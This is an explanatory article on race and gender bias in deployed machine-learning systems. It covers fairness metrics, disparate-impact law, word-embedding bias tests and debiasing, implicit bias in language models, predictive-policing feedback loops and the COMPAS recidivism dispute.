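# Race and gender bias in deployed machine-learning systems

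## The 2017 article and the terms needed to test it

Algorithmic bias means that a computer system treats some groups of people worse than others, systematically and without good reason. Much of the research on it concerns race and gender, and much of it concerns learned models, which are programs whose rules a computer fits to example data instead of a programmer writing them by hand. Courts use such models to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Hospitals use them to pick patients for extra care, employers to sort applications, and police to match photographs of faces. In October 2017 the journalist Will Knight argued in a short MIT Technology Review article, *Forget Killer Robots—Bias Is the Real AI Danger*, that bias in these systems was a more important danger than the super-intelligent machines then in the news. Most of the article's claims can be checked against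 later evidence.

Knight's article centers on John Giannandrea, who then ran AI and search at Google. Giannandrea made the remarks before a Google conference in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The conference was the first symposium of an initiative on how people interact with AI systems, which Wattenberg and Viégas (2017) had announced that July in *PAIR*. Google's *PAIR Symposium 2017* (2017) gives the date as 26 September. About 100 people came, perhaps half from Google, according to the live notes in Joho the Blog's *Google AI Conference* (2017), whose author warns of bad paraphrasing. According to the same notes, Giannandrea told the audience that Google had put much effort into "inclusive data sets".

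Google also sold machine learning. In March 2017 it gave all customers access to a service for training their own models, alongside ready-made ones for images, speech, translation and job search (Li, 2017, *Announcing Google Cloud Video Intelligence API, and more Cloud Machine Learning updates*). Li, chief scientist of Google's cloud AI business, wanted the technology to serve organisations "of any size, industry or sophistication".

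### Five claims

1. Biased data make biased systems. "If we give these systems biased data, they will be biased," Giannandrea said, and called this the real safety question.
2. Such systems already affect people in medicine and law. Knight's legal example was COMPAS, a score that the company Northpointe sold to predict reoffending. For medicine Knight named no case and wrote only that algorithms "may already be subtly distorting" the care people receive.
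3. Opacity hides the bias. Northpointe kept the workings of COMPAS secret, and Knight added that many of the most powerful models are so complex that publishing the data or the algorithm may not be enough.
4. Easy cloud tools will spread models to people less able to notice bias. The tools soon came. In January 2018 Google launched *Cloud AutoML* to "lower the barrier of entry", and Google offered it to businesses "with limited ML expertise". Whether more bias followed is a separate question.
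5. Superintelligence is not imminent and gets too much airtime. Giannandrea saw "no technological basis" for thinking it close. Days before the symposium Huddleston (2017), in Fortune, had quoted Giannandrea's view that AI systems were "not nearly as general purpose as a 4-year-old child".

The headline makes a stronger claim than the article. Knight wrote that distorted medical care and criminal justice were "surely a lot more important than killer robots, at least for now", but the headline omits "at least for now". The comparison with killer robots is also Knight's own. In the quoted remarks, Giannandrea objected to the idea of a sudden leap to machines that make humans obsolete, and did not mention armed robots.

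The article offers little evidence. Its only documented case of racial bias is COMPAS, and Knight wrote cautiously that the news organisation ProPublica had found evidence that the model "may be biased against minorities". The article gives no case of gender bias. It mentions Facebook's news feed because Karrie Karahalios, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, had shown that users generally do not understand how Facebook filters it, but that finding concerns opacity rather than race or gender. For the claim that bias was already pervasive, Knight relied on unnamed experts and an earlier piece, *Biased Algorithms Are Everywhere, and No One Seems to Care* (Knight, 2017), which had warned of harm to "poorer communities and minorities".

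### From examples to a decision

Testing the first claim requires some idea of how data get into a model. To build a model for a court, a developer collects records of past defendants: their age, the charge, the number of earlier arrests, and whether police arrested them again within two years. These records are the training data, and the recorded outcome, in this case whether there was a new arrest, is the label. A fitting procedure then searches for the rule that best predicts the labels from the other facts. Least squares, a familiar procedure, picks the rule with the smallest total of squared differences between predictions and recorded outcomes. The training examples are the model's only source of information about what a risky defendant looks like. The Google researcher Maya Gupta compared such examples to role models in a talk at the same symposium, which Joho the Blog also took notes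 on.

The model outputs a score. For a person with characteristics *x*, the ideal score is *r*(*x*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *X* = *x*), the share of people with exactly those characteristics who have the outcome. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, likens this to a lookup table. Real data leave most rows empty. No court has hundreds of records of 23-year-olds with four earlier arrests and a burglary charge, so the fitted model has to estimate their score from records of roughly similar people.

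To make decisions from a score, somebody has to set a threshold, the score above which a person is flagged. Where to set it depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. An agency that thinks it worse to flag a harmless person than to miss a dangerous one will set the threshold high, so it will wrongly flag fewer people but miss more dangerous ones. More data can improve the score, but people still have to decide how to weigh the two mistakes.

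### One hundred defendants

Suppose a court uses a model to score 100 defendants, 50 from group A and 50 from group B. For simplicity, the model gives only two scores, 6 out of 10 and 1 out of 10, and the court flags everyone who scores above 5. Two years later, somebody checks which defendants have been arrested since.

| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 18 | 6 | 24 |
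| Flagged, no new arrest | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 18 | 36 | 54 |
| Base rate | 20 of 50 = 40% | 10 of 50 = 20% | 30 of 100 = 30% |
| False positive rate | 12 of 30 = 40% | 4 of 40 = 10% | 16 of 70 = 23% |
| False negative rate | 2 of 20 = 10% | 4 of 10 = 40% | 6 of 30 = 20% |
| Predictive value | 18 of 30 = 60% | 6 of 10 = 60% | 24 of 40 = 60% |

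The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome, here a new arrest, whatever the model predicts. The false positive rate is the share of people without a new arrest who were flagged. The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest who were not flagged. Predictive value is the share of flagged people who had a new arrest. People easily confuse these measures because the same errors can be counted as a share of different groups. In group A, the 12 people flagged by mistake are 40% of those without a new arrest and also 40% of those flagged, but the two percentages match only by coincidence. In group B, they are 10% and 40%.

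Overall accuracy is less useful than it sounds. The model classifies 78 of the 100 people correctly, but a model that flagged nobody would classify 70 correctly.

This model is calibrated, which means that a given score corresponds to the same probability of the outcome in every group. In both groups, police rearrested 60% of the people who scored 6 and 10% of those who scored 1 (2 of 20 in group A, 4 of 40 in group B). Yet people in group A who were not rearrested were four times as likely to be flagged as their counterparts in group B, and the model missed people who were rearrested four times as often in group B as in group A. The lecturer of a data-mining course at Carnegie Mellon University calls calibration a very weak requirement, and the error rates in the table are one reason to agree. The dispute over COMPAS came to center on whether any model could have closed the gap.

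Tables like this one rest on the assumption that the flag did not change what happened next, but in real courts it does. If a judge jails the people with high scores, police have no chance to arrest them again, and nobody learns which flags were mistakes. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give a milder example, in which a college flags a student as likely to drop out and the student then gets help and stays.

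### Two legal tests

US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment is treating someone differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral practice harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) describes the steps of a disparate impact claim under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The worker first shows a significant statistical disparity. The employer may respond that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an available alternative that meets its needs and causes less disparity.

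The case concerned promotion exams in the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut. Among candidates for lieutenant, 25 of 43 white firefighters passed, compared with 6 of 19 Black and 3 of 15 Hispanic firefighters. All ten people eligible for immediate promotion were white. With lawsuits threatened on both sides, the city threw the results out. The Court held, by five votes to four, that discarding them was itself disparate treatment, because the city had acted on race without "a strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would have made it liable. An employer who finds that a hiring model favours one group faces much the same dilemma. The disparity alone does not make the model unlawful, and Title VII separately forbids adjusting employment test scores by race.

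In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) traced the difficulty to a conflict between preventing any sorting of people by race and ending the lower standing of particular groups. They concluded that eliminating prejudice would not be enough, and that lawyers would have to rethink what "discrimination" means.

The federal government has been dropping disparate-impact liability. *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What's Next?* (Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues, 2025) describes a December 2025 rule that removed it from the Justice Department's regulations for recipients of federal money. The Education Department did the same in July 2026, as did the health department, according to *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (ABC News, 2026) and *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (LeadingAge, 2026). The health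 rule matters for any federally funded hospital that uses a model to allocate care. In June 2026 the Justice Department also issued an opinion on the employment guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII. It said the guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability without regard to an employer's likely intent. Title VII remains in force, and private plaintiffs can still sue under it and under state law, as *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (HR Law Watch, 2026) points out. The courts will decide the constitutional question.

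### Three things called bias

People outside the courts use "bias" for at least three different things, including unequal error rates and unequal outcomes. The table shows unequal error rates of 40% and 10%. Unequal outcomes are easier to find because anyone can count them before any new arrests. The court flagged 30 people in group A and 10 in group B. A model can produce unequal outcomes without making any errors. If this model had flagged exactly the 30 people whom police later arrested, it would still have flagged twice as many from group A as from group B.

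The scores may reproduce past prejudice without the table showing it. Suppose that both groups committed crimes at the same rate, but police caught offenders from group A twice as often. Every number above could stay the same. The scores would still be calibrated, and a judge who relied on them would mistake police habits for facts about the defendants. To detect this, a researcher would need a measure of offending that did not come from arrests.

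Giannandrea's remark about biased data fits this inherited prejudice best. So does the line under a second headline for the article, reproduced on a blog at CSUN, a California state university, which describes him as worried about systems "learning human prejudices". But ProPublica's evidence on COMPAS, the case Knight cited, was a gap in error rates between Black and white defendants. Either prejudiced data or a difference in base rates can cause such a gap, so the COMPAS finding does not by itself establish Giannandrea's claim about data.

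The problems a study can detect depend on the data available to its researchers. Court records contain both scores and later arrests, so outsiders can calculate error rates for each group, though only as measured by arrests. Researchers who audit a hospital's or welfare office's model with inside data, testing it systematically for differences between groups, can also check whether the label was a fair measure of need. Accuracy tests of face recognition use photographs of people whose identity is known, so the error rates are reliable, but they don't show how the software performs in a police search. In a paired test, a researcher gives a system two inputs, such as CVs, that differ only in a signal of race or gender. If the answers differ consistently, the signal caused the difference, regardless of which answer was better. Wrongful arrests, leaked documents and lawsuits can establish that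 someone was harmed and sometimes how, but give little evidence of how often it happens. To learn whether a model leaves people worse off than judges, doctors or recruiters working without it, researchers have to compare real decisions made with and without the model.

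## How models learn race and gender from text and records

Prejudice can get from data into a model by at least four routes, and the same model can be open to several of them. Giannandrea's warning that biased data make biased systems does not explain these routes.

- The label may record a past decision. If a company fits a hiring model to its own records of whom it hired, the model will reproduce the preferences of its old recruiters. Health spending raises a similar problem as a label for illness, because it depends on who received care.
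- Deleting the race or gender column leaves proxies behind. A proxy is a recorded quantity that stands in for another, as a postcode stands in for race in a segregated city.
- The training data may contain few examples from some group. A program fitted mostly to standard English may misread a dialect that seldom appears in its examples.
- The model's decisions can shape its later training data. A hiring model gets feedback only on the people the company hired, as Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, point out.

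### Words as vectors

Many programs that handle text represent each word as a list of numbers, called a word vector or word embedding. GloVe, a widely used method, builds these vectors from counts of how often words occur near each other. Words that appear in similar surroundings get similar vectors, so the vector for "doctor" is close to the one for "surgeon" even if the two words rarely appear in the same sentence.

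The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, cos(*u*, *v*) = *u*·*v* / (|*u*| |*v*|), where *u*·*v* means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, and |*u*| is the length of *u*. For *u* = (3, 4) and *v* = (4, 3), *u*·*v* is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. Vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1, and vectors at right angles have a cosine of 0.

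Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, used cosines to look for prejudice. They took their design from the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into categories as fast as they can. People are usually quicker when the categories they have to pair fit together in their minds, such as flowers with pleasant words. The version for vectors, the Word Embedding Association Test, replaces reaction time with cosine similarity. It needs two sets of target words, *X* and *Y*, such as male and female names, and two sets of attribute words, *A* and *B*, such as career and family words. Each target word *w* gets a score:

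*s*(*w*, *A*, *B*) = average cosine of *w* with the words in *A* − average cosine of *w* with the words in *B*

The effect size compares the two sets of targets:

*d* = (average *s* over *X* − average *s* over *Y*) / standard deviation of *s* over all the target words

A toy version with invented cosines has two names on each side, one career word and one family word.

| Name | Cosine with "salary" | Cosine with "home" | *s* |
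|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Paul | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Amy | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Joan | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

The male names average 0.2 and the female names −0.2, a gap of 0.4. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.224, so *d* = 0.4/0.224 = 1.79, out of a maximum of 2. To test whether chance could explain the gap, the researcher reshuffles the names between the two sets and counts how often the gap is at least as large. There are only six ways to divide these four names, and one of them is the original, so a gap this large would occur by chance one time in six. With eight names in each set, there are 12,870 ways.

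Caliskan and colleagues used ready-made GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text. They first confirmed that flowers were closer than insects to pleasant words (effect size *d* = 1.50). European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were (*d* = 1.41). Male names were closer to career words and female names to family words (*d* = 1.81). The researchers left out some African American names because they were too rare in the web text.

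These figures can't be compared directly with those from human subjects, some of which look smaller (the career test gave 0.72), because the human test uses the spread between people and the vector test uses the spread between words. Even among vector tests, *d* is a poor measure of strength. If every cosine in the toy table were a tenth as large, *d* would still be 1.79, although the names would hardly differ. *ML-EAT* (2024) proposes a version with several levels because the original reduces the results to one effect size and one p-value. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias. The direction of the associations is better supported, because the team replicated every human association it tried.

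Some of what the vectors contain is accurate. Across 50 occupations, Caliskan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between how strongly an occupation's vector leaned towards female words and the percentage of its US workers who were women in 2015. So a model can learn to link nursing with women from text that merely describes the workforce, even if none of the writers were prejudiced. This becomes a problem if a program uses an accurate average to judge an individual, for instance by ranking a woman lower for an engineering job because most engineers are men. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) argued in an earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, that only knowledge of a society can separate harmful regularities from harmless ones, so an algorithm alone can't remove the harmful ones.

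### Removing gender from the vectors

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) tried to remove at least the gender associations from word vectors trained on Google News articles. Arithmetic on such vectors can solve analogies, because the difference between "man" and "woman" is close to the difference between "king" and "queen". The same arithmetic completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

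To find out how common such answers were, the team generated 150 pairs of the form "she is to *x* as he is to *y*" and had ten US crowd workers judge each one. At least half the workers rated 29 of the pairs as stereotyped, such as nurse and surgeon, and 72 as appropriate, such as queen and king. The scoring formula depends on the difference between *x* and *y*, so it can only return two different words. It could never return "she is to doctor as he is to doctor", which makes the best-known examples look somewhat worse than they should.

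To reduce the bias, Bolukbasi and colleagues used ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", to calculate a single direction that captured most of the difference between female and male words. They then removed that direction from every word that ought to be neutral. For example, if the vector for "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8) and the first number measures gender, setting that number to zero and rescaling the vector to length 1 gives (0, 1). They also moved pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that "babysit" was equally close to both. The adjusted vectors performed about as well as the originals on standard language tasks.

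Bolukbasi and colleagues also saw that gender associations could persist indirectly, through words that don't refer to women but can serve as proxies for them. "Receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and by their measure gender accounted for 67% of its similarity to "softball".

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed how much gender bias remained after the correction. They took the 500 most female and 500 most male words from the original vectors, leaving out words like "mother" that are gendered by definition, and used a standard clustering program to sort the corrected vectors into two groups. The groups matched the words' original gender leanings 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the correction and 50% for guessing. In a second experiment, a classifier trained on 1,000 gendered words predicted the leanings of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy.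 A rival method, which restricted gender to one number in each vector during training, did no better, since the classifier reached 96.5% accuracy on its vectors.

The correction failed because it changed each word's relation to "he" and "she" but mostly preserved the relations among the other words. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg warn that a CV classifier could learn to favour men from cues like these even if it is not given applicants' gender. Their experiments used the most strongly gendered words, so the accuracy would probably be lower for an average word, but a model needs only some strong cues to infer gender after that column is deleted from the data.

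### Chatbots that pass the usual tests

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, also learn from web text. According to *AI biases as asymmetries*, that text represents groups unevenly and links them to different attributes, and language models need uneven patterns of word use to work. Developers therefore leave the patterns in place and train the models further to avoid offensive answers.

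Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, which the journal PNAS published in 2025, asked what that extra training leaves behind. OpenAI's GPT-4 did well on the usual tests. When a question gave too little information to say, for instance, which of two people had behaved badly, it correctly declined to choose 98% of the time. The team then gave it a list of words and told it to write one of two group names beside each. The score is

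bias = share of group *a*'s words that fit the stereotype of *a* + share of group *b*'s words that fit the stereotype of *b* − 1

A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means a perfect match with the stereotype. In one typical answer, GPT-4 divided 14 school subjects between "girl" and "boy". Five of the seven it gave to "girl" were in the arts or humanities, and five of the seven it gave to "boy" were sciences, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. When the choice was between "black" and "white", it put all eight unpleasant words with "black" and all eight pleasant ones with "white", for a score of 1.

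Bai and colleagues found such associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes across eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The exceptions were Asian and Hispanic names. For sexual orientation, the association was reversed and favoured gay people. Larger models tended to score higher than smaller ones.

The sorting task leaves little room for a neutral answer. Anyone told to divide "wedding" and "office" between Julia and Ben might follow the stereotype without believing it, and Bai and colleagues say they would not necessarily want a model to score zero, since it might be unable to recognise a stereotype. So they also had GPT-4 write short profiles of Julia and Ben, then choose who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. A one-point rise in the sorting score was associated with 2.7 times the odds of a stereotyped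 decision. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its first answer may have influenced its second.

Much of the effect also depended on the forced comparison. When the researchers asked about one person at a time, 91% of GPT-4's answers supported a female student studying science, and 100% supported her studying the humanities. Asking a chatbot to rank two candidates against each other is therefore riskier than asking it to assess each against a fixed standard.

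The models in the study date from 2023 and early 2024, so their exact scores are a poor guide to later models. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence from Zhao and colleagues that training against overt bias may not change the hidden associations, much as Gonen and Goldberg found for word vectors. In their review *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), Lin and Li called research on reducing these associations "still limited". *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (2026) examined the problem in clinical decisions, where a biased choice could affect someone's treatment.

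### Two districts with equal crime

Text already contains its associations when a developer collects it, but with feedback, the model's own output helps produce the bias. Suppose two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime, but police have sent 60 patrols to North and 40 to South. Each patrol found one crime, so the records show 60 crimes in North and 40 in South. A model fitted to these records will estimate that North has 50% more crime than South.

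Which crimes the police find next depends on how they use the estimate. Suppose they have another 100 patrols to send. If they divide the patrols in proportion to the crimes on file, 60 go to North and find 60 crimes, and 40 go to South and find 40. If they send every patrol to the district with the higher estimate, they find 100 crimes, all in North.

| Crimes on file, North and South | Patrols in proportion | All patrols to the top district |
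|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 and 40 (60% North) | 60 and 40 (60% North) |
| After one round | 120 and 80 (60% North) | 160 and 40 (80% North) |
| After two rounds | 180 and 120 (60% North) | 260 and 40 (87% North) |

Under the first policy the old imbalance persists indefinitely, and under the second it grows. In both cases the files seem to confirm the model's estimate. The police could find the error by dividing recorded crimes by patrols, which gives one crime per patrol in each district, but a model given only the crime counts cannot do this.

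### The Oakland simulation

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) looked for racial bias in police records from Oakland, California, using an algorithm published by the company PredPol. The algorithm divides a city into small squares and gives each one a background crime rate. It raises the rate after every recorded crime and then lets the increase fade, as seismologists do for aftershocks. Race is not an input, but location can be a proxy for it. According to The Markup (2021), PredPol has said that leaving race out "eliminates the possibility" of the civil rights violations seen with other systems.

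Lum and Isaac chose drug crime because they could estimate drug use from a national health survey instead of police records. They combined the survey with a simulated population that matched Oakland's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but recorded drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two clusters of mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods than elsewhere. They then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal between the two groups.

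That twofold gap came from the old police records, before any feedback. Lum and Isaac studied feedback in a separate simulation, which assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. With those extra crimes in the data, the algorithm predicted an ever larger gap between targeted and untargeted areas. Because the 20% is an assumption, the simulation shows that a feedback loop could form but not how strong it would be in a real city.

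Critics objected that PredPol does not forecast drug crime, that it uses crime reports instead of arrests, and that people do not always take drugs where they live. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG). The Oakland files were crime reports, including some that led to no arrest. About 65% of the incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. On the choice of drug crime, Lum said the argument applies to any police records that miss some crimes more than others. This is a fair defence of the mechanism, but it doesn't show that the twofold figure holds for burglary or car theft, where victims have more reason to call the police.

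### An urn model of patrols

The two-district example also leaves out chance. Ensign and colleagues modelled chance with an urn of red and black balls. Each colour stands for a district, and each ball stands for a crime on file. Every day the model draws a ball at random and sends the only officer to the district of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, the model adds another ball of that colour. The basic version assumes that the officer finds crime at its true rate and that nothing else enters the files.

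If crime is equal, the long-run share of red balls follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With 60 red and 40 black balls, that share averages 60%, give or take about 5 percentage points, and does not tend toward the true figure of 50%.

A small difference in crime between the districts changes the outcome. Suppose an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other. If the second district has a share *x* of the balls, its expected share of new balls is 11*x* / (11*x* + 10(1 − *x*)). This is 52.4% when *x* is 50%, and it exceeds *x* at every point between 0 and 100%. Ensign and colleagues prove that the second district eventually receives all the patrols, although from an even start the number of balls would have to grow billions of times over before that district held 90% of them. Their simulations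 with Oakland data used larger differences in crime and let old records expire, as PredPol does. Over 1,000 simulated days, a district that should have received 57% of patrols ended up with all of them.

Calls from the public weaken the loop, because residents report crimes whether or not a patrol is nearby. If crime is equal and residents report it equally, the formulas bring the shares back to 50%. If crime differs, the shares are still wrong, but by less. In practice, residents do not report equally. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues in which districts where victims seldom went to the police got too few predicted hot spots.

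Ensign and colleagues also propose a fix that doesn't change the software. If a district gets 90% of the patrols, the police would discard 90% of the crimes that patrols find there before updating the model. This works in the simulations, but it depends on officers finding crime at its true rate everywhere.

### Patrols in Los Angeles and Baltimore

In an experiment between 2011 and 2013, three divisions of the Los Angeles police gave patrol officers a daily map of 20 target areas. Each day's map was randomly selected to come from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and the officers did not know which. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference between algorithm days and analyst days in the proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested. Arrests inside the target areas were roughly twice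 as high on algorithm days, but those areas also had more crime, so arrests per crime were no higher.

The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which come mostly from victims, so the feedback loop was much weaker than one based on drug arrests. The trial also compared the algorithm with human analysts, whose maps may have had the same bias, and Brantingham and colleagues say they cannot tell whether arrests were biased on both the algorithm's days and the analysts' days. Brantingham and Mohler had helped write the trial's main report in 2015, and several of its authors had a financial stake in PredPol, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*.

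Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and compared predictive software with the older practice of sending patrols to places with many past crimes. Both produced feedback loops. The software was fairer and more accurate at first, but its bias grew faster. Where the extra patrols go depends on whose crimes are already on record, and in some runs they went to white neighbourhoods, the reverse of the Oakland result.

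### From an association to a harm

An association between "nurse" and "she" in a table of numbers can lead to someone losing a job only if an employer uses a product in which that association changes a decision. Bolukbasi and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a search engine ranking a computer scientist called John above an otherwise identical one called Mary. Bai and colleagues cite earlier studies that found little correlation between bias inside language models and bias in the tasks people use them for, and the candidates in their own experiments were fictional. Similarly, in the Oakland study, Lum and Isaac calculated where the software would have sent patrols in 2011, but police did not use it to direct patrols.

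## The COMPAS court records and the fairness theorem

Courts used COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), unlike the Oakland forecasts, which police never used to send patrols. Florida's open-records laws let outsiders compare COMPAS scores with defendants' later arrests. Tim Brennan, a statistics professor, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections program in Michigan, founded Northpointe in 1989 and built COMPAS there. According to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), officials had used it to assess more than a million offenders since 1998.

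### The questionnaire and the score

According to *Machine Bias*, ProPublica's May 2016 investigation, COMPAS uses 137 questions, some answered by defendants and the rest filled in from criminal records. The questions ask whether a parent ever went to prison, how many friends take illegal drugs, and whether the defendant agrees that "a hungry person has a right to steal". None asks about race. The software turns the answers into several scores from 1 to 10, including one for the risk of any new crime and one for the risk of violent crime. Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

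The formula is secret; Northpointe told ProPublica that it includes education and employment but would not give the calculations. The company has also said that most of the 137 items do not affect the risk score. According to its *Official Response to Science Advances*, they measure "needs factors". By January 2018 Northpointe was trading as equivant, which sells COMPAS as part of the Northpointe Suite. In 2022 *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* still described COMPAS as one of the most used risk tools in the United States, with separate versions for women, young offenders and people who have served long sentences.

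Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Wisconsin used them at every stage from sentencing to parole. In 2013 a Wisconsin prosecutor and defence lawyer agreed on a year in county jail for Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. Judge James Babler saw that COMPAS rated Zilly a high risk for violence, rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. On appeal Brennan, who designed COMPAS, testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. Babler then cut the term by six months to 18 months, which he said was probably what he would have given without the score. Field studies are needed to show how judges respond to such scores in general.

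### ProPublica's test

Few people had checked such tools for racial bias before 2016. A researcher who helped review 19 of them told ProPublica that she could find no substantial set of US studies on the question.

ProPublica's reporters explained their method in a companion paper, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* by Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016). They obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched these people to court records by name and date of birth, and found mistakes in just under 4% of a sample of 400 matches. They counted a new offence if it led to a jail booking within two years, excluding traffic tickets and missed court dates. That left 7,214 people who the reporters believed had either been followed for two years or been arrested again sooner.

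They counted every score of 5 or more as "higher risk" because Northpointe wrote in its guide that medium and high scores "garner more interest from supervision agencies".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher score, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low score, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
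| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher score. Among those who were rearrested, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low score.

Across all races, police rearrested 61% of the people with higher scores, which ProPublica called "somewhat more accurate than a coin flip". Police rearrested 31% of low scorers, which is a fairer comparison than a coin flip. For violent crime, 20% of those with higher scores had a new arrest, about two and a half times the 8% among low scorers. The other four out of five people flagged for violence were false alarms.

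ProPublica then tested whether other facts could explain the racial gap. Larson and colleagues found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score for general crime, and 77% more likely for violent crime, after controlling for age, gender, earlier offences, the seriousness of the charge and later rearrest. These percentages describe the model's baseline defendant, a man aged 25 to 45 with no earlier offences, a felony charge and no later arrest. His chance of a higher general score, calculated from the published coefficients, is about 18% if he is white and 26% if he is Black. For violent crime, the figures are about 10% and 17%.

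The 45% and 77% figures are weaker evidence of bias than they seem, because Northpointe's formula uses facts that ProPublica did not hold constant, such as schooling and jobs. Differences in those facts could account for some or all of the remaining gap, but the facts may also be proxies for race. Brennan told ProPublica that it is hard to build a score without items that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that leaving them out makes the score less accurate.

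### The company's reply

Northpointe answered with a 37-page critique. According to equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the company argued that ProPublica had used the wrong statistics and that the data did not support the charge of bias when analysed with the "correct classification statistics". Northpointe preferred to compare predictive values. Among defendants with higher scores, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants had no new arrest, so by this measure the tool was slightly harsher on white defendants.

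The company also accused ProPublica of ignoring the difference in base rates. In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica cited its regressions and the likelihood ratio, which is the share of rearrested people who were flagged divided by the share of people not rearrested who were flagged. The ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. This was a mistake, because the likelihood ratio measures how much a flag raises the odds of a new arrest, and the final odds also depend on the starting odds. White defendants started at 0.65 to 1, and multiplying by 2.23 gives 1.45 to 1, or 59%. Black defendants started at 1.06 to 1, and multiplying by 1.61 gives 1.70 to 1, or 63%, as in the table.

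ProPublica had a better answer to Northpointe's objection that counting medium scores as higher risk inflated the false positives. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 and above, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The gap narrowed in percentage points, but the ratio between the rates rose from two to three. The error rates therefore still differed by race at the higher threshold, but Northpointe's point that a higher-risk score meant roughly the same thing for both groups also stands.

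### The criminologists' reply

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three criminal justice researchers with no stake in COMPAS, criticized ProPublica more harshly. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* argued that ProPublica had not tested for bias as psychologists and educators define it. In those fields, a test is biased if the same score predicts different outcomes for different groups, and a difference in average scores is not enough to show bias.

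They ran that test on 5,278 of the same defendants. Police rearrested 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants rated low risk, 53% and 56% of those rated medium, and 73% and 75% of those rated high. Adding race to the score did not significantly improve the prediction of rearrest. The scores also ranked people about equally well in both groups. When one defendant who was rearrested was compared with one who was not, the rearrested defendant had the higher score 69% of the time among white defendants and 70% among Black defendants.

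The match was less close for violent crime. Among defendants rated high risk, police rearrested 38% of white and 47% of Black defendants for a violent offence, and Black defendants also had higher rates in the other two risk bands. The difference was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, gender and the exact score. If the difference is real, the violence score understated Black defendants' risk of arrest, the opposite of the bias ProPublica alleged.

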